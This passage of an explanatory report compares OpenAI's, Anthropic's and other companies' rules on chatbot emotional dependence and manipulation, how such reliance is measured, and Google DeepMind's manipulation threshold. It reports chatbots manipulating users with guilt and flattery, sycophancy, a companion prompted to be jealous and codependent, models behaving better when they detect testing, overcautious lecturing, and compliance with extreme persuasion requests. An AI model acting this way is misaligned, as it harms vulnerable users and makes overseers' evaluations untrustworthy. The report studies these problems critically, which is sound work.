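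The section has "root" authority, the highest of five levels, so neither users nor outside developers can override it. A company that builds a companion app on OpenAI's models cannot legitimately instruct the models to turn users against their friends. This rule is much firmer than any of the general guidelines.

The rule is harder to apply than the examples suggest, because a person's desire for human company fades over weeks and the model may see only one conversation. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the assistant rarely knows a user's full situation. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, OpenAI also shortens it, giving priority to the newest and most relevant messages. The model could then lose earlier mentions of a user's friends just when it would be significant that the user had stopped mentioning them.

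OpenAI also explains that the Model Spec describes the model, not the whole product, which includes features such as memory. The section on real-world ties therefore has no rules on what a memory feature should store or how OpenAI should retire a model that people have become attached to.

### OpenAI's rule on manipulation

OpenAI covers manipulation under a separate heading, "Don't have an agenda". It tells the model never to steer a user "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", and lists psychological manipulation as one form of steering, along with concealing relevant facts and selectively emphasising some viewpoints. It does not define manipulation there.

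The wording fits a model with political opinions better than it fits a companion app, because when a companion pleads with someone not to log off, the agenda is usually the company's. When that company is OpenAI, its commitment on revenue and time spent on the site applies. OpenAI has also pledged not to allow its models to be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. An outside developer whose persona sulks at every goodbye probably violates the spirit of that pledge. It is less clear whether the developer also breaks the rule on real-world ties, because a single sulk is unlikely to reduce anyone's desire for human company.

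Companies present some changes that bear on manipulation as changes in style. In March 2026, OpenAI announced an update to one of its ChatGPT models that reduced teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…", and described it as an improvement in tone. Those phrases work much like the farewell messages in companion apps that hint at something the user would miss by leaving.

### Stricter rules for teenagers

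OpenAI is more restrictive with users aged 13 to 17. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced four commitments for this group: to put safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, to encourage offline relationships, to treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults, and to be transparent. The model should take extra care with romantic or sexualised role-play and with requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. When OpenAI's age-prediction system gives an uncertain result, the user gets the version for minors but can then prove they are an adult.

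In August 2026 OpenAI extended these rules to how the model presents itself. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the model should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* quotes another rule that the model "shouldn't call itself a friend". Teenagers also get reminders to take breaks, and parents with linked accounts can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable.

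A ban on the word "friend" is easy to check, unlike a ban on encouraging dependence. It also fits a trial's finding that relationship-seeking behaviour by a chatbot increases attachment, though the participants were adults. The ban's weakness is that much of the sense of relationship comes from users themselves. A fifteen-year-old who confides in ChatGPT every night may think of it as a friend even if it never uses the word.

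### Claude's constitution

OpenAI writes rules with levels of authority, whereas Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's Constitution*, mostly describe the values they want Anthropic's model to apply with its own judgement. They concede that this makes the model's behaviour somewhat less predictable and harder to evaluate.

Under Claude's guidelines, Claude should not be sycophantic or try to foster excessive engagement or reliance if this doesn't serve a person's "genuine interest". Acceptable reliance is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection", such as asking for a piece of code with no wish to learn how to write it. Reliance becomes a problem if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence is bad for them. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other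 good sources of support.

Askell and Carlsmith then say that people return to a trusted friend because the friend adds something to their lives, but return to many apps because they feel a compulsion to. They want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. Someone who opens the app each night with a slight sinking feeling is closer to compulsion. The contrast resembles the separation of "liking" from "wanting" that Kirk and colleagues measured.

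The constitution also expresses the hope that people will leave a conversation feeling better off. That feeling is a poor guide on its own, since better moods after conversations did not lead to better emotional or social health in the same trial. The constitution does tell Claude to weigh a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, but Claude can see only the immediate effect from inside a chat.

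The document later defines manipulation, under honesty, as influencing people "through illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". Claude may present evidence and arguments, and it may appeal to emotion where the appeal is accurate and relevant, but it may not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. For example, it could remind a tired student that she was dreading tomorrow's exam and would feel better for some sleep, but it could not tell her that it had been about to reveal something wonderful to keep her talking.

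This is more useful than OpenAI's undefined term, and the ban on exploiting weaknesses covers guilt trips. Role-play is harder because the honesty rules apply only to sincere statements, so Claude does not break them by playing a part the user requested, such as a jealous boyfriend who sulks. Yet the woman whose AI companion threatened suicide was frightened even though she knew he was not real. The constitution's broader provisions on avoiding harm would have to protect someone in her position.

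The constitution's hard constraints, a short list of things Claude must never do, cover matters such as weapons of mass destruction but not dependence or manipulation. Askell and Carlsmith want honesty, including the ban on manipulation, to work almost like a hard constraint, but they leave dependence to judgement. OpenAI nearly reverses this emphasis, with a detailed, fixed rule on relationships and a sketchy one on manipulation.

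Askell and Carlsmith also warn against training a model to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, a rule many people would consider obviously safe. They worry that a model that learns to do this even when it doesn't help may come to treat protecting itself as more important than the person it is talking to, because narrow habits tend to affect a model's wider behaviour. The rule would also be tiresome for people going through ordinary grief, such as the death of a pet.

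OpenAI reaches a similar position in a different way. In the Model Spec's example of a bad reply to a suicidal user, the assistant first says it is not a therapist and then gives a phone number. In the good reply, it responds to what the user has written before giving crisis numbers.

### Rules at other companies

Few other developers have published anything as detailed on this subject. In 2025, Google's policy guidelines for the Gemini app listed kinds of harmful output, such as dangerous instructions and sexually explicit material, but had no category for emotional dependence. Google researchers had published *The Code That Binds Us*, a paper on relationships between people and AI assistants, the year before.

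In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats with its characters for users under 18 by late November, and would limit them to two hours a day in the meantime. Adults kept the feature, with a notice that the character is not a real person and that they should treat what it writes as fiction. The notice may help people who are confused about what they are talking to, but many dependent users already know that it is not a person. Weizenbaum's secretary, for example, knew that ELIZA was a program and still wanted him to leave the room while she talked to it.

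Reuters revealed in August 2025 that an internal Meta document permitted the company's chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, removed the passage after Reuters asked about it, and later said it was training its AI to avoid inappropriate romantic conversations with teenagers.

While OpenAI and Anthropic were treating dependence as a side effect to limit, xAI had written it into the instructions for Ani, an animated companion it launched in its Grok app in July 2025. According to a prompt quoted in press reports at the time, the character was to act as the user's girlfriend in a codependent relationship and be extremely jealous.

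### A user who prefers AIs to people

The differences are easiest to see in one case. Someone tells a chatbot that they like talking to AIs more than to real people.

OpenAI published a sample reply to this remark in October 2025. In it, the assistant thanks the user and explains that it is there to add to the good things people give them, not replace those things. It points out that real people can surprise and challenge them, then asks what makes talking to it feel easier. That question is the most useful part of the reply, because the user may answer that their colleagues mock their stammer, or that they moved to a new town and know nobody, and the conversation can then be about something that might change.

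The constitution doesn't prescribe a specific reply, so Claude's reply should depend on who is writing. Suppose a man has a few old friends and sees his sister on Sundays, but knows nobody who shares his passion for railway signalling. On reflection, he would probably endorse his reliance on Claude, and Claude could simply discuss signalling with him. Now suppose a woman sends the same message but has stopped answering her sister's calls. Claude should be kind about her preference while taking an interest in what happened with her sister. If nothing else in the conversation distinguishes the two cases, Claude has to ask or guess.

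OpenAI's reply would serve the woman well but mildly irritate the man. It tells him he deserves connection with others, which he already has. He might reasonably feel lectured, and Askell and Carlsmith say that a model can be overcautious by lecturing people who haven't asked for ethical guidance.

The difference grows if the user also asks not to be told to see people. OpenAI's rule has root authority, so the user cannot switch it off. The model could honour the request for an evening without breaking the rule, as the reply to the lonely user shows, but it could not agree that other people aren't worth the trouble. Claude should give the request real weight, because it concerns the user's own life, and balance it against any signs that the user is withdrawing. By the tenth such evening, Claude has a stronger reason to speak up, but still no fixed limit like the one on OpenAI's model.

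OpenAI's published reply, which says the model is "really glad" that the user enjoys their talks, would need editing for a fifteen-year-old. The phrase is ordinary politeness with an adult, but it arguably implies feelings, which the August 2026 rules forbid with teenagers. Character.AI would not let the teenager have the conversation. A companion that followed Ani's reported instructions would presumably express delight at the user's message and suspicion of the sister.

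None of the four general guidelines would change the wording of any reply, but they might have led a developer to think about the case before launch, which has some value.

### What people would endorse on reflection

People can endorse their own dependence, which is an obvious difficulty for Anthropic's test. In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described the extreme case of a willing addict, who is content to crave a drug. An unwilling addict craves it just as much but wishes that the craving did not move him. If endorsement is all that matters, the willing addict's dependence is not a problem.

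A user may be content with a chatbot for worrying reasons. People often adjust their wishes to what they can get, so a woman with no friends nearby may decide that friends were always overrated. The chatbot can also contribute to the user's preference for it, as Ibrahim and colleagues' trial of sycophantic chatbots suggests. If it helps make someone's friends seem like hard work, that person will sincerely report that they prefer the chatbot.

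Defenders of the test can reply that it concerns what a person *would* endorse on reflection, which may differ from what they endorse in the moment. The philosopher John Christman has proposed that a desire is a person's own if they would not have resisted its development had they paid attention to the process. To apply this, someone could tell the woman that her companion had agreed with nearly everything she said for six months, and that people who use such chatbots tend to find friends more tiring. On Christman's account, the reliance is her own if she shrugs and carries on, but not if she feels cheated, even if she was happy the day before.

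This appeal to autonomy is a good reply. It explains why manipulation and dependence belong in the same discussion, since an attachment produced by guilt and flattery is unlikely to last once the person understands how it came about. It also allows for people who, like the railway enthusiast, understand what they are doing and want to continue.

This test is hard to apply in practice because Claude has to imagine what the user would conclude on reflection, using only the information in the chat. Claude could ask, but the user would then be reflecting while talking to the chatbot they depend on, and a model that tends to agree with people is a poor judge of whether someone should talk to it less. Asking how the last month has gone would be better than asking about tonight. It would be best to ask someone who has just spent two weeks away from the chatbot, but no company rule provides for this.

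Making the reflection too ideal is also dangerous. Isaiah Berlin warned in 1958 that people who claim to know what someone's "real" self wants can bully the actual person in its name. The more informed and calm Anthropic imagines the reflecting user to be, the more its own view of a good life can shape what it thinks that user would want. Askell and Carlsmith seem aware of this. They want Claude to avoid imposing its own notion of what is good for people, and to draw on widely shared ideas about being a good presence in someone's life, such as that flattery and fostering isolation are corrosive. This helps with flattery, on which there is wide agreement, but helps less in deciding how many evenings a week of talking to Claude are too many.

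### The charge of paternalism

Critics may call company rules on reliance paternalistic, meaning that the rules interfere with people for their own good without their consent. These critics can fairly ask why a software firm should decide how a lonely adult spends an evening, when the same firm would not tell a novelist to stop writing and go to a party.

OpenAI's position is open to criticism on its own principles. In the Model Spec, OpenAI says it wants to avoid being paternalistic and so prefers to make most instructions easy to override. It reserves root authority mostly for preventing catastrophic risks, physical harm and illegal acts, and for protecting the order in which the model obeys instructions. Respect for real-world ties has root authority even though it fits none of these categories. OpenAI justifies such rules as necessary across the broad range of people who use its models,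 but it is doubtful that this one is necessary for the railway enthusiast.

The objection is strongest for people with few alternatives. A housebound man whose friends have died gains little from a reminder that real people can surprise him. A young woman whose family would throw her out if they knew she was gay may be right to talk to a chatbot first. Both companies' rules assume that human companionship is available and mostly good for people, which is true for most users but badly wrong for some.

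The autonomy objection has much less force against restrictions on what the chatbot itself may do. When OpenAI forbids its model to tell a user that it sees them as nobody else could, the user keeps every choice they had before, including the choice to stay up all night talking. The same is true of Anthropic's ban on exploiting psychological weaknesses. Both bans protect the user's ability to decide, so a critic who cares about autonomy ought to want them. An adult might still object that they enjoy an adoring companion and know it is a game. Denying them one does reduce their freedom, but the loss is fairly small while most other products offer such companions.

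Unrequested encouragement to see other people is mildly paternalistic. It is friendly to say it once, but people soon confide less in a friend who says it every evening. Askell and Carlsmith offer a sensible check, which is to imagine two newspaper reporters, one writing about harm done by AI assistants and the other about preachy ones, and to try to give neither of them a story. The check will not settle hard cases, but anyone using it has to consider the railway enthusiast's irritation.

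Closing the service to a whole group, as Character.AI did with open-ended chat for minors, is the strongest interference and needs the strongest reason. The users' age is one such reason, since few people object in principle to paternalism towards children. But a teenager who had come to rely on a character still lost it, with less than a month's notice. Manzini and colleagues hold that a company should be committed to the needs of people who depend on its product, and this condition applies to protective decisions too.

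## How emotional reliance is tested and measured

Developers test whether a model follows rules about dependence by scoring its replies to difficult messages. Estimating how many users show signs of dependence is a separate task. Companies often publish both figures together, and the two are easy to confuse.

### From a definition to a score

OpenAI starts with a "taxonomy", its term for a detailed guide to one kind of sensitive conversation. The guide on emotional dependence describes warning signs in users and the replies OpenAI does and doesn't want. OpenAI asked outside mental health experts to review its guides, and it used the guides both to train the model and to judge it. A good score therefore shows that the model has learned to follow the guides, but doesn't show whether the guides are good for users.

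The test for emotional dependence contains more than 1,000 difficult conversations. The model writes the next reply in each one, and a second language model checks that reply against OpenAI's policy. The score, which OpenAI calls "not_unsafe", is the share of replies that break no rule, so a reply can pass without being helpful.

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5 had raised the score from 0.507 to 0.976. The share of replies that broke a rule fell from about half to about one in 40.

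OpenAI estimated from real use of ChatGPT that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed signs of heightened attachment. If the users who showed these signs sent as many messages as everyone else, about a fifth of their messages showed them. They probably sent more, which would make the share smaller. A weekly figure leaves out people who showed no signs that week but do at other times, so the share who show signs at some point in a year may be well above 0.15%.

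### Hard cases and ordinary use

OpenAI built the test around cases in which its existing models were not yet replying well, because a test on which models score almost perfectly cannot show further progress. It warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The score of 0.507 therefore does not mean that ChatGPT mishandled half of its emotional conversations, and the actual share cannot be worked out from this test.

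A test like this also measures progress incompletely. It shows whether a new model still makes the old model's mistakes, but it may include few of the mistakes that only the new model makes.

OpenAI measured the effect of its October update in three ways. The share of bad replies fell by 95% on the hard test and, by OpenAI's estimate, by about 80% in recent ChatGPT traffic. Clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable replies in challenging conversations, although they compared the new model with the older GPT-4o and did not always agree with each other. All three results suggest a real improvement, but the largest figure comes from a test that OpenAI designed and graded automatically, using the same guide it had trained the model on.

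A newer method better approximates the error rate in ordinary use. Before releasing GPT-5.6 in July 2026, OpenAI took a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and classified the results. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI forecast that about 0.02% of the new model's replies would break the company's mental health policy, down from 0.03% for the previous model. That policy covers signs of delusions, psychosis and mania, so the figure does not measure dependence.

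The sample included only users who let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models. The new model also rewrites just one reply, so the method cannot show how a conversation would have gone with the new model from the start.

### Simulated users

OpenAI's 2026 tests use simulated users who respond to the model's replies, rather than user messages written in advance. The simulations are realistic but deliberately put the model under pressure. An automated grader checks every reply, not just the last one.

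The table shows OpenAI's main scores for emotional dependence. A score of 1 means no graded reply broke a rule. The August 2026 scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update that also introduced tests for users under 18.

| Test | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Hard conversations, last reply (October 2025) | GPT-5, August version | 0.507 |
| | GPT-5, October version | 0.976 |
| Simulated users, every reply (July 2026) | GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.857 |
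| | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.953 |
| | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.985 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 0.915 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.953 |
| Simulated users, every reply (August 2026) | GPT-5.5 Instant, June version | 0.989 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | 0.961 |
| Hard conversations, under-18 rules (August 2026) | GPT-5.5 Instant, June version | 0.937 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | 0.921 |
| | GPT-5.6 Luna, August version | 0.927 |

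Scores are comparable only within the same test, because OpenAI changes its policies, graders and conversations over time. In the July test, the share of replies that broke a rule rose from 1.5% for GPT-5.4 to 8.5% for GPT-5.5, then fell to 4.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Scoring replies individually can make a conversation look safer than it is. If each of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies independently had a 4.7% chance of breaking a rule, the rate in the July test, a conversation with 20 replies would have only a 38% chance of containing no violation (0.953^20). In practice, failures probably cluster, so that some conversations go badly wrong and many contain no violation. OpenAI's average would be the same whether one user heard "you only need me" eight times in one evening or eight users each heard it once, although those users would be in different positions.

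Simulation results do not always match real use. In August, GPT-5.6 Sol scored significantly worse on self-harm than the model it replaced (0.901 against 0.967). But OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional dependence when it tried the new model with real users. It said it would investigate the discrepancy. The simulated users may be harsher than real ones, or the live trial may have missed a small increase in rare undesirable replies.

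The under-18 tests apply OpenAI's stricter rules for teenagers to some of its most challenging real examples. The differences between models on emotional dependence were not statistically significant.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six under-18 categories, including emotional dependence. OpenAI found the largest gains in eating disorders and in age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. GPT-5.6 Sol had already scored 0.921 on emotional dependence in August, which left limited room for improvement. Astra also did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in the conversations with simulated users, where the two smaller GPT-6 models that followed, Sol and Luna, showed no significant change.

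OpenAI ran Astra's under-18 tests with the protections for minors switched on, so the results apply to teenagers whom ChatGPT has identified as minors. They provide little evidence of how Astra would respond to a fourteen-year-old misclassified as an adult.

A model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested. In simulated coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated 8.83% of the time, compared with 0.75% in the real work OpenAI based them on. OpenAI did not report this measurement for emotional conversations. If Astra also recognises simulated lonely users and behaves better with them, its scores on those tests will be too high.

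### How often Claude flatters people who ask for advice

Anthropic has measured how often Claude is sycophantic. This does not measure dependence, but it seems relevant because people who used a sycophantic chatbot in a trial by Ibrahim and colleagues became less satisfied with their social lives.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) draws on a random sample of 1 million conversations from March and April 2026. After the sample was filtered for unique users, an automated tool picked out about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. A Claude model then judged whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position under pressure, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly.

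Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations. The rate was 25% when people asked about relationships and 38% when they asked about spirituality. Relationships still accounted for more cases because people asked about them more often. In some conversations about relationships, Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. In others, it helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

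Pressure from users seems to contribute to sycophancy. People pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% elsewhere. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without.

Anthropic used these patterns to create artificial relationship conversations for training. In a stress test, its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions. Anthropic gave each model part of a real conversation in which an earlier Claude had been sycophantic and asked it to continue as if the earlier replies were its own, so the result does not mean that the rate in everyday use fell from 25% to 12.5%. Anthropic also changed many other things between the two models and says it cannot tell how much the new training data contributed.

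The study offers a small clue about dependence in the 22% of cases where people mentioned also seeking support elsewhere, such as from family, friends or professionals. The others may have done so without mentioning it, so the figure does not show how many people rely on Claude alone.

Earlier tests of the Claude 4.5 models show how much results depend on the method. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.5 single messages that indicated a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, the model responded appropriately 98.6% of the time. In longer conversations on these subjects, it did so in 86% of scenarios. The two tests are not strictly comparable, since the longer one covered more ambiguous situations and had additional criteria, such as whether the model offered resources without being overbearing.

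The sycophancy results differed even more. In one test, a Claude model acted out worrying scenarios with Opus 4.5 over dozens of exchanges, and Opus 4.5 scored at least 70% lower on sycophancy than the older Opus 4.1. But when Opus 4.5 had to continue older conversations that might already have been sycophantic, it corrected course only 10% of the time, compared with 37% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, and found that users could experience this as excessive. Anthropic had not selected the conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed no correction.

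Anthropic researchers have also looked for conversations that could leave people less in control of their own beliefs and decisions. In a January 2026 study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, they found severe potential for this in fewer than one in 1,000, with higher rates in personal matters such as relationships. Users tended to rate these conversations more favourably than others, so a company that looked only at user ratings could mistake a growing problem for a success.

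### Signs of dependence in donated conversations

Most of these tests grade the model, but Nguyen and colleagues examined what users write. Their Taxonomy of Relational Risks lists 14 user behaviours that may indicate emotional overreliance, such as treating the AI as a genuine companion, letting it judge their feelings, or writing that they need nobody else. It also lists 35 kinds of relational harm, from sadness to the breakdown of a marriage. They drew the behaviours from 44 published studies and the harms from another 69.

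The researchers applied the taxonomy to conversations that users of Character.AI and Replika had donated to an earlier study. After removing those that were only role-play, they had 114 transcripts from 110 adults. Three to five people labelled every message in each transcript, and the researchers kept the labels that a majority supported.

At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 72 transcripts (63.2%), and observable harm appeared in 12 (10.5%). Only 9.8% of users' messages showed any of the behaviours, and about 60% of those messages were in five transcripts.

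The most common behaviour was treating the AI as a genuine companion, which appeared in 58 of the 72 transcripts. One user, for example, asked a chatbot for stories about its life as a spy. The next most common was sharing details of one's private life. Nguyen and colleagues do not consider either behaviour harmful in itself, so the 63.2% figure is not the share of conversations that showed overreliance. Clearer warning signs were much rarer. Five transcripts contained claims that only the AI could meet the user's needs, five contained statements that the user had no need to talk to others, and one showed a compulsive return to the chatbot.

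Some of the harms are also more convincing than others. When one man told Replika that his wife was cheating on him, it asked for his name. He was heartbroken and felt that it wasn't listening, so the chatbot clearly made a bad moment worse. Another user found a chatbot comforting, and talking to it made them realise how lonely they had been. The researchers counted this as a negative emotion arising from the relationship, but the realisation might also have been useful.

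The comparison between the two parts is also partly circular. The study finds that emotional dependence often occurs alongside harm, but its list of harms includes "dependency" and "attachment", which account for 24 of the 117 instances.

### How well software detects the signs

Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether language models could find the 14 behaviours. They ran three openly available models, Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7, on their own computers so that no outside company would see the conversations. Each model judged one message at a time, with up to five messages before and five after it for context.

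They scored detection with F1, a standard measure that combines precision and recall. Precision (P) is the share of flagged messages that show the behaviour, and recall (R) is the share of real cases that the detector finds. F1 equals 2PR / (P + R), so it is high only if both are high. They called a detector satisfactory if its F1 reached 0.70 for the behaviour itself and 0.80 on average across messages with and without it.

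Twelve of the 14 behaviours had at least one satisfactory detector. The best one for claims of exclusivity scored 0.957. No detector found any of the five statements about having no need for other people, or the one case of compulsive return. These samples are too small to show that detection is impossible. But exclusive and compulsive use are central to what Nguyen and colleagues mean by overreliance, so these are two of the behaviours a company would most want to find.

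The detectors would probably also do worse in a real product. The researchers tried many combinations of model and instructions on the same data and reported the best one for each behaviour, so the scores may partly reflect luck. They also made the behaviours artificially common in the test, where one message in five showed the behaviour being detected. In the actual conversations, users made claims of exclusivity only 16 times in 12,726 messages. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of the remaining messages would produce about 127 false alarms and at most 16 correct flags. Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating their scores as estimates of precision in real use.

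### Limits of donated data

Of the 303 people in the original survey, 167 agreed to share their chats, and some of those provided only screenshots. Those who agreed may differ from those who refused. People might well refuse because they are ashamed of spending every night with a chatbot or because they regard the relationship as private. The sample also includes only English speakers aged 18 or over, and no conversations in ChatGPT or Claude.

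Most of the records are short as well. For the 63 people whose chats had usable dates, the median history covered less than two and a half hours. A few people had used their companions for months, which raised the average to 92 days. The typical transcript is therefore too short to show anyone becoming dependent.

The researchers also knew only what users typed about their lives. A man who has stopped seeing his friends may never mention it to his chatbot, so the true rate of harm among these users could be higher than 10.5%. The rate among chatbot users in general could be higher or lower. One of the researchers, Munmun De Choudhury, disclosed that she serves on OpenAI's expert council on well-being.

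### Why most alarms could be false

The difficulty with rare behaviours applies to people as well as messages. Suppose a company screens a million users for emotional dependence, and 0.15% of them are dependent. Its detector finds 90% of the dependent users (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of everyone else (its specificity). These figures are illustrative, except for the 0.15%, which is OpenAI's.

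| | Dependent | Not dependent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flags are correct, or about 12%. The detector wrongly flags just 1% of people without the problem, but there are so many of them that these false flags greatly outnumber the dependent users it finds. Even if the company raised specificity to 99.9%, more than four flags in ten would still be wrong. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its own system, comparing it to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

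Errors of this kind affect estimates of prevalence too. If *q* is the share of users a detector flags, *s* its sensitivity and *f* the share of unaffected users it flags by mistake, then the true share *p* is

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

If a detector flags 0.15% of users, finds 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, the true share is about 0.06%. If it flags the same 0.15% with no false alarms but finds only half of the real cases, the true share is 0.3%. OpenAI published its estimate without the sensitivity or false-alarm rate needed to correct for these errors. It calls the number its best current estimate and says it may change materially.

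The company in the example could reduce false flags by acting only on users whom the detector flagged in two separate weeks. If errors in the two weeks were independent, this would leave 1,215 dependent users and about 100 others, so more than nine flags in ten would be correct. But errors often repeat, as when a novelist drafting a love story with a chatbot looks emotionally attached to it in both weeks.

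The harm a false alarm does depends on how the company responds. Gently asking the novelist how their week has gone would do little harm, but locking their account would do a lot.

### Tests by outsiders

Developers write and grade most of the tests described so far, so independent work is valuable even when it is small. INTIMA, a benchmark that researchers at the AI company Hugging Face released in 2025, comes closest to measuring a model's part in emotional dependence. It gives a model 368 short messages of the kind people send to AI companions and scores whether each reply reinforces the companionship, maintains a boundary or does neither. All four models in the original study reinforced companionship more often than they maintained boundaries. Reinforcement is not always bad, however. A warm reply to someone who had a good day at work might count as reinforcement, and few people would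 object to it.

Common Sense Media (2025), an American organisation that advises families on media, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI in conversations about teenagers' mental health. It found that they handled explicit references to suicide significantly better than before, but judged them unsafe for the full range of conditions that affect young people. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, notes that all four did better on single explicit messages than in longer conversations, where they missed warning signs.

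Vals AI also describes a study in *JMIR Mental Health* in which 10 therapy and companion chatbots were given dangerous or unwise proposals from fictional teenagers. The chatbots endorsed the proposals in 19 of 60 cases. This score measures how often chatbots support bad ideas, but it doesn't measure dependence, since a teenager could become dependent on a chatbot that rejects every bad idea.

Outsiders can also use Petri, a freely available tool from Anthropic in which one model tests another and a third grades the conversation. Anthropic reported that its own 4.5 models had the best sycophancy results of the leading models it tested in November 2025. Anyone can repeat the comparison, although Anthropic designed the test.

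### Harm that builds up over months

Suppose a woman starts talking to a chatbot after a divorce. On the first night she writes that she can't face phoning anyone. The chatbot replies that this is understandable and offers to listen, which is a good reply by most of the standards above. She writes much the same thing on 80 of the next 100 nights and gets a similar answer each time. By then two friends have stopped inviting her out.

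A grader who saw any one of these replies on its own would probably pass it, so a chatbot with a perfect score could still contribute to the woman's isolation. A grader might also wrongly fail the same reply for not mentioning other people, if the woman had cried with her sister all afternoon and only wanted company before bed.

Longer simulations solve part of the problem because they can reveal a model that follows its rules for five replies but breaks them in the thirtieth. But a simulated user has no friendships that could suffer, and a test that runs in a few minutes cannot show how someone is affected over several months. The randomised trials did better by following real people for several weeks, but a company cannot run a month-long trial before every model update.

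Nguyen and colleagues recommend tracking how several behaviours develop and combine over time, and scoring each one separately. Someone who lets a chatbot settle every argument with her husband has a different problem from someone who panics when the app is down, and a single "overreliance" score would hide this difference. They also suggest combining transcripts with usage times and users' own reports. Researchers would probably learn more by asking the woman whether she had seen a friend that week than from any of her 80 messages.

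These measurements require a company to keep and analyse months of very private conversation. Nguyen and colleagues warn that such monitoring could become surveillance, especially if the company kept the results as a profile of each user. A company could also use a list of its most attached users to sell them something.

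## Manipulation in frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework can set a threshold at which a developer must act, whereas a test score alone creates no such obligation. Google DeepMind has such a threshold for manipulation, OpenAI dropped its own in 2025, and Anthropic has none.

### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines thresholds called critical capability levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Version 3.1, published in April 2026, includes one for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if, by talking with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes settings, and if this would reasonably result in "additional expected harm at severe scale".

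"Additional" means beyond what would happen without generative AI. A model that is no better than a brochure at persuading people to make bad investments would therefore stay below the level. The framework gives no figure for "severe", and the company decides which contexts are high-stakes. The company calls the level exploratory and says it may change substantially.

Google DeepMind tests each new frontier model before its first general release. It also sets an alert threshold slightly below the critical level, because a model may improve before the next full assessment. If a new Gemini model crosses the alert threshold, the company must work out how close the model is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. Most plans will centre on safeguards. But if the company still judges the risk acceptable and the critical level distant, the plan may include moving the alert threshold.

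Google DeepMind can still release a model that reaches the critical level, but it must first develop safeguards, such as extra training, monitoring or account suspensions, and test how robust they are. It must then write a safety case, which is an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal body must approve it. The framework also recommends tighter security for the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, because anyone who stole them could remove the safeguards.

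When weighing the risk, the company may consider whether a rival already offers an equally capable model with weaker protections. This is reasonable for a single release, since a fraudster could use the rival's model instead. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a staff member at the research organisation GovAI, describes the new version as an improvement. It also notes that the framework doesn't specify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

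### Results for Gemini

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the critical capability level for harmful manipulation. In a study of 610 people in the UK, the company told the model to persuade users of a position and gave it manipulative techniques it could use. On most measures, the model changed beliefs and behaviour more than a set of flashcards did, but it did not do significantly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company says the results did not come near the alert threshold, but it gives no figure for that threshold, so outsiders cannot tell how far below it the results were.

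Gemini 3 Pro also used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, even when it was only instructed to help a simulated user reach a decision. This had little effect on the verdict, because the company judges the level mainly by whether people change their beliefs and behaviour. A model could therefore use more of these cues with every release without approaching the threshold, as long as it became no more effective at changing what people believe and do.

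Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) again assesses manipulation alongside weapons and cyberattacks, but it evaluates misuse safeguards only for weapons and cyberattacks. The framework requires safeguards against manipulation before release only once a model reaches the critical level.

The level also does not measure how readily a model helps a manipulator. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) reported that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request to persuade in tests covering subjects such as radicalisation, without a jailbreak (a trick for getting round safeguards). OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent models almost never complied on extreme topics.

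According to Google DeepMind's own report, outside testers sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on extremism and threats to democracy and found few overtly harmful responses. Both findings could be right if the testers did not count a calm, fluent case for an extreme view as overtly harmful.

### Nine experiments on changing people's minds

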